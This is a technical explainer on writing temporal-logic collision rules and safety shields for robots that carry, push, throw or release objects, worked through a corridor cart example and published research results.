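# Collision specifications for objects a robot carries, pushes or releases

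## What does a robot's collision rule check, and how can it miss the objects the robot moves?

A collision specification is a precise rule about how near a robot may come to people and things, or how hard it may touch them. Engineers write these rules, often in temporal logic, so that a program can test them, either on a recording of a finished run or, many times a second, on what the robot is about to do next. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about how things change over time. The rules often concern only the robot's own body, but a robot may also carry boxes, push carts, hand over tools and sometimes drop what it is holding. Any of these objects can hurt a person even while the robot itself keeps its distance. A *manipulated object* is any object whose motion the robot causes by holding, supporting, pushing, throwing or dropping it.

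A robot is pushing a 60 kg cart, 1 m long, down a corridor. Its collision rule requires at least 0.5 m between the robot and any person at all times. Someone steps out of a doorway, and the front edge of the cart hits them in the shins. The nearest part of the robot is at the cart's rear edge, 1 m away from the person, so the rule still holds and a log of the run would show no violation.

The case is invented, but robots do perform this task. In *ForPC* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid robot uses a controller trained entirely in simulation to push a loaded four-caster platform trolley that weighs 12 kg without its payload.

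### From a sentence to a formula

The corridor rule starts from the *state*, written $x$: the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment, such as joint angles, speeds and the positions of robot and person. A *trajectory* $x(t)$ gives the state at every time $t$. A *predicate* is a statement about the state at one moment that is true or false. In signal temporal logic (STL), the language most used for quantities that vary continuously, a predicate has the form $\mu(x) \ge 0$, where $\mu$ turns the state into a number. For the corridor,

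$$\mu(x) = d(\text{robot}, \text{person}) - 0.5\ \text{m},$$

with $d$ the shortest distance between the two.

STL then adds time. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) builds the language on one operator, "until". The formula $\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}_I\,\varphi_2$ means that $\varphi_2$ becomes true at some time within the interval $I$, and that $\varphi_1$ holds at every moment before that. "Eventually", $\mathcal{F}_I\,\varphi$, means that $\varphi$ is true at some time within $I$. "Always", $\mathcal{G}_I\,\varphi$, means that $\varphi$ is true throughout $I$, which is the negation of "eventually not $\varphi$". The corridor rule becomes $\mathcal{G}\,(\mu(x) \ge 0)$.

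A bare yes or no is not much help to someone who wants to know how close a run came to trouble. *Robustness*, written $\rho$, is a number for that: positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule, negative if it breaks it, and larger in size the clearer the case. For a predicate, it is simply the value of $\mu$. "Not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Eventually" takes the best moment in the interval and "always" takes the worst:

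$$\rho_{\mathcal{G}_I\varphi}(x,t) = \min_{t' \in t+I} \rho_\varphi(x,t').$$

"Until" combines the two. For each moment at which $\varphi_2$ might come true, it takes the smaller of $\varphi_2$'s value at that moment and $\varphi_1$'s lowest value up to then, and it keeps the highest result.

In the corridor, the person never gets closer than 1 m to the robot, so the robustness of the run is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 m. If the distance is measured from the cart instead, the robustness is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 m. Both values are correct, but only the second accounts for the cart, which hits the person.

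A sensible collision rule can easily leave out the object the robot carries. *A Signal Temporal Logic Planner for Ergonomic Human–Robot Collaboration* (Silano, Afifi and colleagues, 2023) specifies a mission for a drone that carries tools to workers on power lines. The drone must stay in its workspace, keep clear of towers and cables, never approach a worker from behind, hover long enough for the handover and return to a refilling station. All the location predicates constrain the position of the drone's centre of mass. The mission represents the tool only through a whole number, the drone's remaining payload capacity. A planner then searches for the trajectory with the highest robustness, which amounts to the largest margin for the drone. It uses a smoothed version of robustness because plain minima and maxima are awkward to optimise. Leaving out the tool's shape matters little for a spanner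 tucked under the airframe, and a designer can widen the forbidden regions a bit to be safe. But it would be a serious gap for a two-metre pole, and a high robustness score would not reveal it.

### What a shield computes

A formula does not stop a robot. For that, designers add a *safety shield*, a program that checks each action a controller proposes and replaces it if it cannot verify that the action is safe. Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021), in *SHARP*, give the general form. The designer names a failure set, the states that must never occur, and finds a safe set $\Omega$ that does not overlap it, together with a backup policy $\pi^s$ that keeps the state inside $\Omega$ whatever the human does. If the controller proposes action $\tilde{u}_t$, the shield outputs

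$$u_t = \begin{cases} \tilde{u}_t & \text{if no human action can take the next state out of } \Omega,\\ \pi^s(x_t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The state in this definition combines the robot's state with the human's. Hu and colleagues apply it to cars on a highway, where those two states are enough. If a robot pushes a cart, the same state has no coordinate for the cart, so no failure set defined on that state can include contact between the cart and the person unless the cart's position can be determined from the robot's.

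"Whatever the human does" also needs a computation behind it. The *reachable set* of a system at time $t$ is the set of all states it could be in by then, given bounds on its starting state, its inputs and its disturbances:

$$\mathcal{X}^e(t) = \{\chi(t; x_0, u(\cdot), w(\cdot)) \mid x_0 \in \mathcal{X}_0,\ u(\tau) \in \mathcal{U},\ w(\tau) \in \mathcal{W}\}.$$

Here $\chi$ is the trajectory that results from start $x_0$, inputs $u$ and disturbances $w$. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, note that nobody can compute this set exactly in general, so they compute a larger one that certainly contains it. From the reachable set follows the *occupancy* $\mathcal{O}(t)$, the region of space the body could fill. Suppose a hand moves at no more than 1.6 m/s, the limit they use, and the robot needs 0.3 s to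 stop. The hand's occupancy then extends 0.48 m in every direction from where the hand is now, plus an allowance for measurement error. (An earlier shield from the same group used 2 m/s and cited the same 2010 standard for it, so these bounds are less settled than they look.)

That earlier shield, by Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, shows the whole cycle. A learned policy picks a new goal for the arm perhaps five times a second, while the shield runs at perhaps 250 cycles a second. In each cycle the shield plans one short step towards the goal and, attached to its end, a *fail-safe trajectory*: a braking manoeuvre along the same path that ends in a full stop. It computes the occupancy of every robot link along this combined motion and the occupancy of every human body part over the same time. If

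$$\mathcal{O}^{h}_j \cap \mathcal{O}^{r}_i = \varnothing \quad \text{for every robot link } i \text{ and body part } j$$

in every time interval, the robot may take the step. If any pair overlaps, the robot carries out the last fail-safe trajectory that passed the check. The proof is by induction. The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe, and at each later moment it either has a freshly verified way to stop or is already following an older one.

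The proof fails to cover the cart in two ways. First, the 2024 shield models only robot links, human body parts and large unmovable elements of the environment, such as walls, the floor or a table. A cart on wheels is none of these. Second, the shield tests for constrained contact, in which a body part is clamped and cannot move away. To avoid needless slowdowns, it rules out clamping wherever the gap between a robot link and an element such as a wall is wider than the body part. If a person stands between the cart and the wall, the robot is a full cart length further back, so the gap from robot to wall is well over 1 m and the test rules out clamping, even though the cart could clamp the person against the wall. Thumm and colleagues designed the shield for manipulator arms, and both simplifications are reasonable for an arm with an empty gripper.

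The rule can also miss a moved object at the end of the fail-safe trajectory. A full stop counts as safe because the standards for industrial robots allow a mode called speed and separation monitoring, which stops or slows the robot before a person can reach it. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the idea beyond arms and gives a complete stop as an example of a safe end state for mobile robots. A stopped robot will not run into a person, although a person can still walk into it. But the cart may still be moving, and the induction relies on the unstated assumption that it has stopped.

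A *control barrier function* reaches a similar guarantee by another route. It is a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. For a system that moves according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, with $u$ the command, the controller may only choose commands that satisfy

$$\nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. Far from danger $h$ may fall quickly; close to zero it may only fall slowly, and at zero not at all. So a state that starts in the safe set stays there, and for this reason Tumova and colleagues match barrier functions to the "always" operator.

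Suppose a robot throws a box, and let $h$ be the distance between the box and a person, minus 0.5 m. Once the box has left the gripper, no command affects its flight, so the term with $u$ drops out of the inequality and the robot can no longer affect whether the inequality holds.

### Ways a robot moves an object

Manipulation research divides these actions into prehensile and non-prehensile. *Efficiently Manipulating Clutter via Learning and Search-Based Reasoning* (2025) defines prehensile actions as those that secure an object with a gripper or suction so that it moves with the end of the arm, and non-prehensile actions, such as pushing, dragging and toppling, as those that apply force without a grasp. *T-DOM* (2024), a taxonomy for handling deformable objects, defines an interaction as prehensile if the contact forces from the robot's hand can stabilise the object without help from gravity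 or a supporting surface.

The division between prehensile and non-prehensile manipulation is too coarse for safety. Carrying a cup on a tray and pushing a crate across the floor are both non-prehensile, but the cup and the crate behave quite differently when the robot brakes. An object already in flight fits neither category because it isn't in contact with the robot. It is more useful to classify objects by how much control the robot keeps over them and whether stopping the robot stops them.

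| How the robot moves the object | Control the robot keeps | What happens when the robot stops |
|---|---|---|
| Firm grip (a box clamped in the gripper) | Full, as long as the grip holds | The object stops with it |
| Loose support or suspension (a cup on a tray, a load on a cable) | Partial, through friction or the cable | The object may slide, tip or swing |
| Pushing (a crate, a cart) | Forward only, without a grip | A crate soon stops through friction; a cart may roll on |
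| Intended release (a throw) | None after release; the robot sets the path beforehand | No effect |
| Accidental release (a dropped tool) | None, and the robot does not choose the moment | No effect |

A firmly held object is the easy case because it effectively lengthens the last link of the arm. *AR-based interaction for safe human-robot collaborative manufacturing* (2019) describes a system that adds the outline of a carried object of known size to the robot's danger zone, so that the arm does not hit the operator with it. *EXACT-MPPI* (2026) does the same for vehicles by treating the chassis and its load as one "effective footprint". The method assumes that this footprint stays fixed relative to the vehicle, so it suits a pallet on a forklift but not a load that swings.

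A robot hits or displaces other objects more often when its collision rule leaves out the object it is holding, even if the grip is firm. Two teams measured this on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles, using a learned policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm motions. Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *WBAG*, counted a run as safe if the robot displaced no bystander object by more than 1 cm. With no filter, 21% of runs were safe. A barrier-function filter that covered the whole arm but not the grasped object raised this to 77.5%, and including the object raised it to 97.4%. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, made the same comparison with a different filter and found that 76.7% of runs were free of collisions when the filter left out the held object and 91.2% when it included it.

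The teams count collisions differently, so 97 and 91 can't be compared directly. The useful comparison is within each pair, where the held object accounted for most of the unsafe runs that remained once the filter covered the arm. The obstacles were tabletop objects and no person was in the scene, so the figures don't measure injuries. They do show that a filter for the full robot body can still miss a large share of collisions in the simplest case in the table.

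A robot controls an object it carries only while the object stays in place. The proof by Wilkinson and colleagues assumes that the object stays rigidly fixed to the arm, and they list objects slipping in the gripper among the causes of the remaining collisions. The fail-safe trajectory may itself make a slip more likely. To brake fast, Thumm and Althoff raise the acceleration and jerk limits to the manufacturer's physical limits, well above the gentle limits for ordinary motion. A weak grip or a loaded tray is therefore most likely to fail during an emergency stop, causing the robot to accidentally release an object it was gripping or supporting.

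A robot pushing an object can press on it but cannot pull it back. *PushAround* (2026), which is about robots that clear a path by pushing obstacles aside, limits the robots' forces by this constraint, called unilateral contact, and by friction. If the robot in the corridor brakes, its hands come away from the cart, which then rolls a distance that depends on its speed, its wheels and the floor.

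A robot that grips a cart's handle rigidly can slow the cart down as well as speed it up, if its arms are strong enough. The same cart can therefore belong in different rows of the table, depending on how the robot holds it. In *The First WARA Robotics Mobile Manipulation Challenge* (2025), one team had its robot pull a cart with both arms, assumed that the hands held the handlebar rigidly, and planned a path with enough clearance for the larger of robot and cart.

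### What has to change

Two tasks follow. The rule must mention the object, and the check must predict the object's motion.

For the rule to cover the cart, the state must include the cart's coordinates, and the formula must include a predicate about the distance between the cart and the person. The formula must also specify when the rule covers the cart. A *tracked object* is a manipulated object that the rule currently covers, from the robot's first contact until a stated end condition. Release is a poor end condition because the cart may still be rolling. "Until the cart is at rest" is closer to what a bystander would want, and STL already has an "until" operator.

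Checking the better rule only against what has already happened improves the log but doesn't prevent the collision, because the rule returns −0.5 m at the moment the cart hits the person. To prevent the collision, the shield needs the cart's reachable set and occupancy for as long as the cart can move, including after the robot has stopped. For a firmly held box, the arm's kinematics supply nearly all of this. For a free-rolling cart, the shield needs a model of the cart and the floor, with bounds on the model's error. Tumova and colleagues single out physical interaction with the environment as especially difficult to model.

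## How can a temporal-logic rule include the objects a robot moves?

Once the state includes the cart's position, heading, velocity, shape and mass, signal temporal logic can express most of what a bystander would want. Writing the formulas is easier than handling contact or deciding when the rule should stop covering an object.

### Four formulas

Write $o$ for an object and $h$ for a body part of a person, and let $d_{oh}$ be the shortest distance between their surfaces. The clearance predicate, and the rule built on it, are

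$$\text{clear}_{oh}:\ d_{oh}(x) - d_{\min} \ge 0, \qquad\qquad \mathcal{G}\,\text{clear}_{oh}.$$

In a recorded run, $d_{oh}$ is the actual distance between the cart and the person. A shield checks future motion, so it uses the distance between the occupancies $\mathcal{O}_o(t)$ and $\mathcal{O}_h(t)$. The predicate then holds only if no possible position of the cart comes within $d_{\min}$ of any possible position of the shin.

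The rule should use the distance between surfaces. SpaTiaL, a logic from 2023, adds geometric predicates such as touching, containment and "left of" to STL. *NL2SpaTiaL* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives SpaTiaL's closeness predicate as $\varepsilon - \lVert p_i - p_j\rVert$, where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the objects' centres. This works for "put the cup near the plate", but a clearance rule that uses centres would fail for the cart, whose centre is 0.5 m behind its front edge. When that edge touches the person's shins, the cart's centre is still at least 0.5 m from the person, so the rule still holds.

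A cruder option is to enclose the robot and object in a single volume. *Distributed Cooperative Manipulation under Timed Temporal Specifications* (Verginis and Dimarogonas, 2016) does this for several arms that rigidly grasp one object. It defines $\hat{L}$ as the largest distance from the object's centre of mass to any point of the arms or the object, in any configuration, and divides the workspace into cells a little wider than $2\hat{L}$. A task such as "never take the object to dangerous regions" then covers both the arms and the object. But a robot and cart with $\hat{L} = 1.5$ m would need cells more than 3 m wide, which is too coarse for a corridor. The single volume also no longer makes sense once the robot releases the object.

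For contact, a designer can choose between geometry and force:

$$\text{touch}_{oh}:\ -s_{oh}(x) \ge 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{touch}_{oh}:\ f_{oh}(x) - f_0 \ge 0.$$

Here $s_{oh}$ is the signed distance, which equals the gap when the bodies are apart, is zero when they touch and is negative when they overlap. The force between them is $f_{oh}$, and $f_0$ is a threshold just above sensor noise. Few robots can measure $f_{oh}$. A wrist sensor responds to a door frame or a stiff wheel much as it does to a shin, and it gives no information about the cart after release.

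Some contacts are harmless, so the next formula permits contact but limits how hard it may be:

$$\mathcal{G}\,\big(\text{touch}_{oh} \Rightarrow E_{\max} - E_{oh}(x) \ge 0\big), \qquad E_{oh} = \tfrac{1}{2} m_o v_{oh}^2,$$

where $m_o$ is the object's mass and $v_{oh}$ its speed relative to the body part. Kinetic energy is only a rough stand-in for harm, and ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that work beside people, sets its limits separately for different parts of the body.

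The last formula concerns letting go. Let $\text{held}_o$ be true while the robot touches or supports the object, and let $\mathcal{X}_\delta\,\varphi$ mean that $\varphi$ holds one control cycle, $\delta$, from now. Then

$$\text{release}_o := \text{held}_o \wedge \mathcal{X}_\delta\,\neg\text{held}_o,$$

$$\mathcal{G}\,\big(\text{release}_o \Rightarrow (\text{clear}_{oh}\ \mathcal{U}_{[0,T]}\ \text{settled}_o)\big), \qquad \text{settled}_o := \mathcal{G}_{[0,\tau]}\big(v_{\text{rest}} - \lVert v_o\rVert \ge 0\big).$$

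In words, whenever the robot lets go, the object must stay clear of the person until it has settled, and it must settle within $T$ seconds. "Settled" means that the object stays slow for a whole window of length $\tau$. The rule uses a window because a tool that slips from a stationary gripper has zero speed at release, so a rule that ran "until the speed is zero" would end before the fall began. After 0.1 s the tool is falling at about 1 m/s, so a window of half a second is enough to keep the rule in force.

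### The corridor run, step by step

Take four moments of the corridor run, half a second apart, with a threshold of 0.5 m.

| Step | Robot–person distance | Cart–person distance | Robot margin | Cart margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 m | 1.0 m | +1.5 m | +0.5 m |
| 2 | 1.6 m | 0.6 m | +1.1 m | +0.1 m |
| 3 | 1.3 m | 0.3 m | +0.8 m | −0.2 m |
| 4 | 1.0 m | 0 m | +0.5 m | −0.5 m |
| **Worst step** | | | **+0.5 m** | **−0.5 m** |

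The worst steps again give robustness values of +0.5 for the robot rule and −0.5 for the cart rule, and joining the rules with "and" gives −0.5. A monitor that tracks the cart raises the alarm at step 3, half a second before the collision.

The energy rule gives a stranger result. Suppose the 60 kg cart rolls at 0.6 m/s towards a person who is standing still at the end. Its energy is 10.8 J, and let the limit be an invented 5 J. An implication is true if its condition is false or its consequence is true, so its robustness is the larger of two numbers:

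$$\rho = \max\big(s_{oh},\ E_{\max} - E_{oh}\big).$$

Over the four steps this gives 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and, at the collision, $\max(0, -5.8) = 0$. The collision has more than twice the permitted energy but scores exactly zero, the boundary between satisfied and broken. Solid bodies do not overlap, so $s_{oh}$ is never negative and the score cannot fall below zero. No collision could therefore clearly break a rule that takes this formula directly from the definitions.

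The usual fix is to count anything closer than, say, 1 cm as contact. The score at step 4 becomes $\max(-0.01, -5.8) = -0.01$. The sign is now right, but the size reflects only the chosen tolerance and would be the same for a cart at twice the speed. With a measured force of 300 N and a threshold of 5 N, the score would be $\max(-295, -5.8) = -5.8$, which reflects the excess energy. But this formula scores +5 at every step before contact, whether the cart is 3 m or 3 mm away. Both formulas also compare metres or newtons with joules, so each term needs scaling before its size means much.

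### Robustness as a guide for optimisation

Planners and learning algorithms use robustness because a small improvement in the motion usually brings a small improvement in the score. This fails at contact, where force jumps from zero and velocity changes almost instantly. If the speed is sampled just after the impact, the log will show the reduced speed and the motion will pass the energy rule. One remedy is to test the energy one cycle before contact, with $\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{X}_\delta\,\text{touch}_{oh} \Rightarrow E_{\max} - E_{oh} \ge 0)$.

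Smoothing helps with the sharp corners of minima and maxima but brings its own error. A common smooth minimum is a weighted average that favours low values:

$$\text{BMin}_\beta(z) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\beta z_i} z_i}{\sum_i e^{-\beta z_i}}.$$

For the cart's four margins and $\beta = 1$ per metre, the smoothed score is −0.15 m, which correctly indicates a collision. Adding six earlier steps with margins of +0.5 m raises the score to +0.14 m, which indicates no collision even though the cart still hits the person.

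Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *Video2STL*, avoid this by averaging only the negative values whenever there are any. On the ten-step example their version gives −0.37 m. The sign has to be right because they train robots on the score. A vision-language model takes a video of a person doing a task and lists the events in a fixed vocabulary that includes Near, Engaged, Grasped, Released, On_support and Static. It then writes STL formulas with all the numbers left blank, and the researchers fill them in from the robot's successful runs. For example, "Near" becomes $\delta_{\text{near}}$ minus the distance between gripper and object, with $\delta_{\text{near}}$ taken from a high percentile of those runs. "Engaged" is the smaller of two margins, one for nearness and one for how far the object has just moved.

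On four simulated tasks (pushing a cube, stacking cubes, standing a peg upright and placing a sphere), policies trained this way succeeded at some point in 85.8% of episodes and were still successful at the end in 67.0%. Policies trained on the simulator's hand-designed reward reached 81.5% and 59.5%. Object predicates can evidently guide learning well enough when the robot's task is to make particular contacts. None of the tasks included a person or penalised hard collisions, so the results don't show whether a robot trained on the same scores would learn to avoid unwanted contacts.

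A planner can also do without slopes and treat each contact as a yes-or-no decision. Verhagen and Tumova (2025), in *Collaborative Object Transportation in Space via Impact Interactions*, plan for free-floating robots that move a passive object only by bumping into it. A typical specification requires the object to be in a goal region at 100 s and requires every robot and object to avoid the obstacles throughout. The planner uses whole-number variables to choose which robot hits the object and when. Each chosen impact fixes the object's new velocity. If a robot of mass $m_R$ and velocity $v_R$ strikes an object of mass $m_O$ and velocity $v_O$, the object leaves with

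$$v_O^+ = \frac{(1+e)\,m_R}{m_R+m_O}\,v_R + \frac{m_O - e\,m_R}{m_R+m_O}\,v_O,$$

where $e$, between 0 and 1, describes how elastic the impact is.

In a corridor task, maximising ordinary robustness gave a plan with two impacts (a throw and a catch) and a margin of 0.4 m. Verhagen and Tumova doubted that this margin was the right thing to maximise, since the main uncertainty lies in the impact. Their second version therefore maximises the velocity error $\delta$ that the plan can tolerate after each impact. An error of $\pm\delta$ grows into a position error of $\pm\delta\,\Delta t$ over a free flight lasting $\Delta t$. The best corridor plan tolerated an error of ±0.019 m/s, which grows to ±0.76 m over 40 s. It used a third impact to bring the object back on course.

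The method worked in simulation and, less well, on hardware that floats on air bearings. The "passive" object ran its own controller to hold its velocity, because an uneven floor would have deflected it. In the hardest trial, with four impacts, the object strayed well off its planned path. The component that corrects the plan during execution does not account for the STL formula, so the actual run may violate the formula even though the original plan satisfied it. These objects also move slowly, without friction, and in straight lines between impacts, so a cart on a real floor will be harder to predict.

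### Contacts the rule has to permit

A rule that forbids all contact would stop the robot from picking anything up. Verhagen and Tumova write an exception into the no-collision condition. Any two bodies may touch at a given time only if the plan lists an impact between them at that time.

The condition takes one line to write but is hard to enforce in the planner, which checks collisions over whole segments of motion using boxes around each segment. Just before and after a planned impact, the robot's and object's boxes almost always overlap, even if the bodies only meet for an instant. Exempting those segments made the optimisation much more complex, so the planner checks only robots against robots and objects against objects, and leaves robot–object collisions to the controller. A shield that checks time intervals is likely to have the same problem, since one permitted touch makes the occupancies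 overlap for the entire interval around it.

Handing a mug to someone requires contact between an object and a person, which is exactly what the clearance rule forbids. The exemption becomes an alternative:

$$\mathcal{G}\,\big(\text{clear}_{oh} \vee \text{handover}_{oh}\big),$$

where $\text{handover}_{oh}$ holds only if $h$ is a hand of the intended receiver, the receiver is reaching for the object, and the relative speed is low, perhaps below 0.1 m/s. It is tempting to write "ignore the mug during a handover" instead. That would also permit the mug to hit the receiver's face, or somebody else entirely. The exemption should name the object, the body part and the phase of the task, and the energy rule should stay in force throughout.

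Even this is too loose for a scalpel or a hot pan, because harm depends on which part of the object touches the hand. A designer can split the scalpel, for example, into a handle and a blade and exempt only the handle.

### Many objects, and objects that push other objects

STL has no operator meaning "for every object". *A Survey of Optimization-based Task and Motion Planning* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a block-stacking task. In the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which is used to describe tasks to planners, one template for moving while holding something works for any object, and it requires a collision-free path for both the robot and the object. In STL, each block needs its own formulas, so three blocks require three "holding" predicates and six for "this block is on that one".

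In collision rules, the number of predicates also grows with the number of people. Five objects and two people with ten body parts each require 100 clearance predicates. A computer can evaluate 100 distances quickly enough, but the list has to exist before the run, and a robot in a warehouse will meet boxes that nobody listed. A program therefore has to hold templates and add a new set of formulas whenever it detects a new object, and the rule doesn't cover objects it fails to detect.

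The same example contains a neat rule about dropped objects. At all times, a block above the table must be in the gripper or on top of another block:

$$\mathcal{G}\,\big(p_{A,z} > 0 \Rightarrow H_A \vee S_{AB} \vee S_{AC}\big).$$

This rules out throwing and dropping in a single line. But "holding" here means that the gripper's position exactly equals the block's, so its robustness can never exceed zero and any sensor noise makes it false. A practical version would need to allow small differences between the two positions.

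A robot can also move objects that it never touches. Suppose the 60 kg cart, rolling freely at 0.6 m/s, strikes a stationary 20 kg bin, with $e = 0.5$. The impact formula gives the bin a speed of $1.5 \times 60/80 \times 0.6 = 0.675$ m/s, faster than the cart. The bin may then hit someone whom neither the robot nor the cart ever reaches. Because the robot's push indirectly caused this motion, the rule must also track any object that a tracked object touches and sets in motion. Requiring that the object be set in motion keeps the list short, because otherwise every wall the cart brushed would be tracked.

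Specifying when the rule applies to an object is awkward in a fixed formula. It is easier to keep a flag $a_o$ in the state for each object and have an ordinary program switch it on and off. The collision rule for every listed pair is then $\mathcal{G}(a_o \Rightarrow \text{clear}_{oh} \vee \text{handover}_{oh})$, which is reliable only if the program sets the flags correctly.

Because there are so many formulas to write, Luo and colleagues train language models to generate SpaTiaL formulas from plain instructions. The model first produces a tree of nested conditions, and a fixed program turns the tree into a formula, so the brackets always match. On the most deeply nested test sentences, a model with 8 billion parameters was right 70.4% of the time with the tree and 48.9% when it wrote the formula directly. On shallow sentences, it was right about 98% of the time either way.

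The tree clearly helps, but 70% is still far too low for a safety rule, because a wrong formula can look as well formed as a right one, and a shield will enforce either. The test sentences also came from a generator, and people's own instructions are likely to be vaguer. It is more convincing to use the method with a person checking the formula before it runs. Luo and colleagues also used the formulas to score several short motions proposed by a learned policy and pick the one with the highest robustness. They present this as a demonstration and don't report how many collisions it prevented.

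### When tracking starts and ends

Tracking starts when the robot first touches an object, either directly or through another tracked object. One way to detect this without a force sensor is to wait until an object near the gripper moves, as the "Engaged" predicate in *Video2STL* does. This is slightly late because a badly stacked box can be about to fall before it has moved measurably, so a cautious designer would start tracking as soon as the gap to the object closes.

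The end is more contentious. The object must be at rest, and the robot must have let go of it, because a box in the gripper of a stopped robot is also at rest. The object must also be able to stay where it is. *Video2STL* shows why with a peg, a tall, narrow object that the robot had to stand on its end. The formula required the peg to be upright, then released, then static. The threshold learned from successful runs counted a tilt of up to 15.9° as upright, but the peg tips over at 11.8°. The robot got the peg upright in 59% of episodes, but the peg was standing at the end in only 5%. Atasever and colleagues attribute the gap to the loose threshold, which let the robot release the peg before it was stable.

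Handovers need a separate end condition, since an object that passes from gripper to hand may never come to rest. Muvvala, Wells and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains*, model a robot and a person who both move objects between a few marked locations. The robot's gripper and the person's hand count as locations, so the state always shows who holds each object. In one of their examples, the person takes a block directly from the gripper. The model leaves out the motion between locations, so it is unsuitable for checking distances. But it supplies the predicate needed for the end condition, $\text{taken}_o$, which is true if a person holds the object and the robot does not.

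An object may still be moving when someone else gives it a new push. The law has dealt with a version of this. Battery, the civil wrong of applying unlawful force to another person, does not require the wrongdoer's own body to touch the victim, so a thrown stone or a pushed cart is enough. In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), Shepherd threw a lighted squib, a small firework, into a crowded covered market, where it landed on Yates's stall. A man named Willis threw it away to protect himself and the goods, and a stallholder named Ryal did the same. It then hit Scott in the face and burst, destroying one of his eyes.

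The majority held Shepherd liable in trespass, which at the time required a direct injury. Chief Justice De Grey reasoned that Shepherd's act continued through the later throws until the squib burst, because Willis and Ryal had acted to save themselves. Blackstone dissented, reasoning that the wrongful act was complete once the squib lay at rest on the first stall and that others did what followed.

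Blackstone's test is the "at rest" condition, but the case shows its weakness, since a lit firework lying still on a stall is no less dangerous. A robot can also leave objects in a dangerous state, such as a cart on a slope or a box balanced on an edge. De Grey's view suggests a rule for interventions. If the person in the corridor shoves the oncoming cart away from their shins and it rolls into someone else, the shove is part of the same event and tracking should continue. If the cart has stood safely by the wall for ten minutes before someone pushes it, the push starts a new motion and the robot's rule no longer applies.

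The comparison only goes so far. The court was deciding who should pay, and battery requires intent, whereas a shield only needs to know which motions to check. It can afford to track an object for too long, at the price of some unnecessary stops. So the safer choice is to end tracking only on stable rest or a clear takeover:

$$\text{end}_o := \big(\neg\text{held}_o \wedge \text{settled}_o \wedge \text{stable}_o\big) \vee \text{taken}_o.$$

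The specification needs a separate rule for where the robot may leave an object, because a crate standing still in a dark doorway satisfies the end condition but can still trip someone.

### From one trajectory to all of them

Everything so far evaluates a formula on one trajectory. A shield has a reachable set, which stands for infinitely many. In 2016, Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, in *STL Model Checking of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, introduced reachset temporal logic for this purpose. It works on a *reach sequence*, a function $R(t)$ that gives the reachable set, or a larger set containing it, for each time. Its new operator, $A$, means "for all states in the set":

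$$R \models A\varrho \iff \text{every state } r \in R(0) \text{ satisfies } \varrho.$$

The clearance rule becomes $\mathcal{G}_{[0,T]}\,A\,\text{clear}_{oh}$, which means that at every time up to $T$, the cart and the person are far enough apart in every possible state. Other "always" rules are equally simple to convert.

The energy rule has to become $A(\neg\text{touch}_{oh} \vee E_{oh} \le E_{\max})$, with the whole condition inside the operator. Suppose that in some possible states the cart is slow and touches the person, and in the others it is fast and does not. Every state obeys the rule, but a program that tests the two halves separately will reject this safe motion, because "no state touches" and "all states are slow" are both false. If the program stores the set as one range of positions and one range of speeds, it loses the link between position and speed and has to allow for a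 fast cart that touches the person.

"Eventually" is harder because a reach sequence does not record which earlier state led to which later one. For example, a cart might start 2 m before a doorway 0.5 m wide and move at a constant speed between 0.5 and 0.7 m/s. It passes through the doorway at any of these speeds, but at the fastest it has left after 3.6 s, and at the slowest it arrives only after 4 s. The set of possible positions is therefore never entirely inside the doorway, and the reach sequence is not enough to show that the cart passes through. Computing separate reach sequences for the slower and faster speeds reduces the problem. The release rule also uses "eventually", to require that the object settle, but this causes little difficulty. A cart that has stopped usually stays stopped, so it is enough to check a time by which the cart would have stopped even in the slowest case.

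Roehm and colleagues also give a translation from STL and prove that it loses no information beyond what the reach sequence has already lost, provided the formula and the sets use matching time steps. Placing $A$ before every predicate instead is safe but can reject formulas that hold. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) builds on the translation and uses the same time step for the reachable sets and the logic, so a program can evaluate the formula directly on the computed sets.

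A set can also contain both good and bad states, in which case neither "true" nor "false" fits. *Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Lercher and Althoff, 2024) adds two values. "Unknown" means that the set contains both kinds of state, and "inconclusive" means that the program has not yet computed the set for that time. The check runs while the program computes the sets, and it stops once it has a verdict.

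For the cart, suppose the gap starts between 0.95 and 1.05 m and shrinks at 0.5 to 0.7 m/s. The predicate "at least 0.5 m" is true up to 0.64 s, unknown until 1.10 s and false after that. If the program has computed the sets only up to 0.9 s, the verdict on the whole "always" rule is inconclusive, because later sets could still make it false for every possible cart. But some possible carts have already broken the rule by 0.9 s, so a shield that guarantees safety must treat "unknown" as a refusal without waiting for a final verdict.

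Wide bounds on the cart's motion therefore cause many needless stops. *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) tries to resolve undecided verdicts by computing the reachable sets incrementally. For systems whose uncertainty has no firm bound, *pacSTL* (2025) estimates the reachable sets from data and carries their statistical guarantee over to the STL verdict. Such estimates may be easier to obtain than a hard bound for a cart with worn wheels on an unfamiliar floor, but the shield can then guarantee safety only with a stated probability.

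## What do ISO/TS 15066 and ISO 10218-2 say about objects that hit people?

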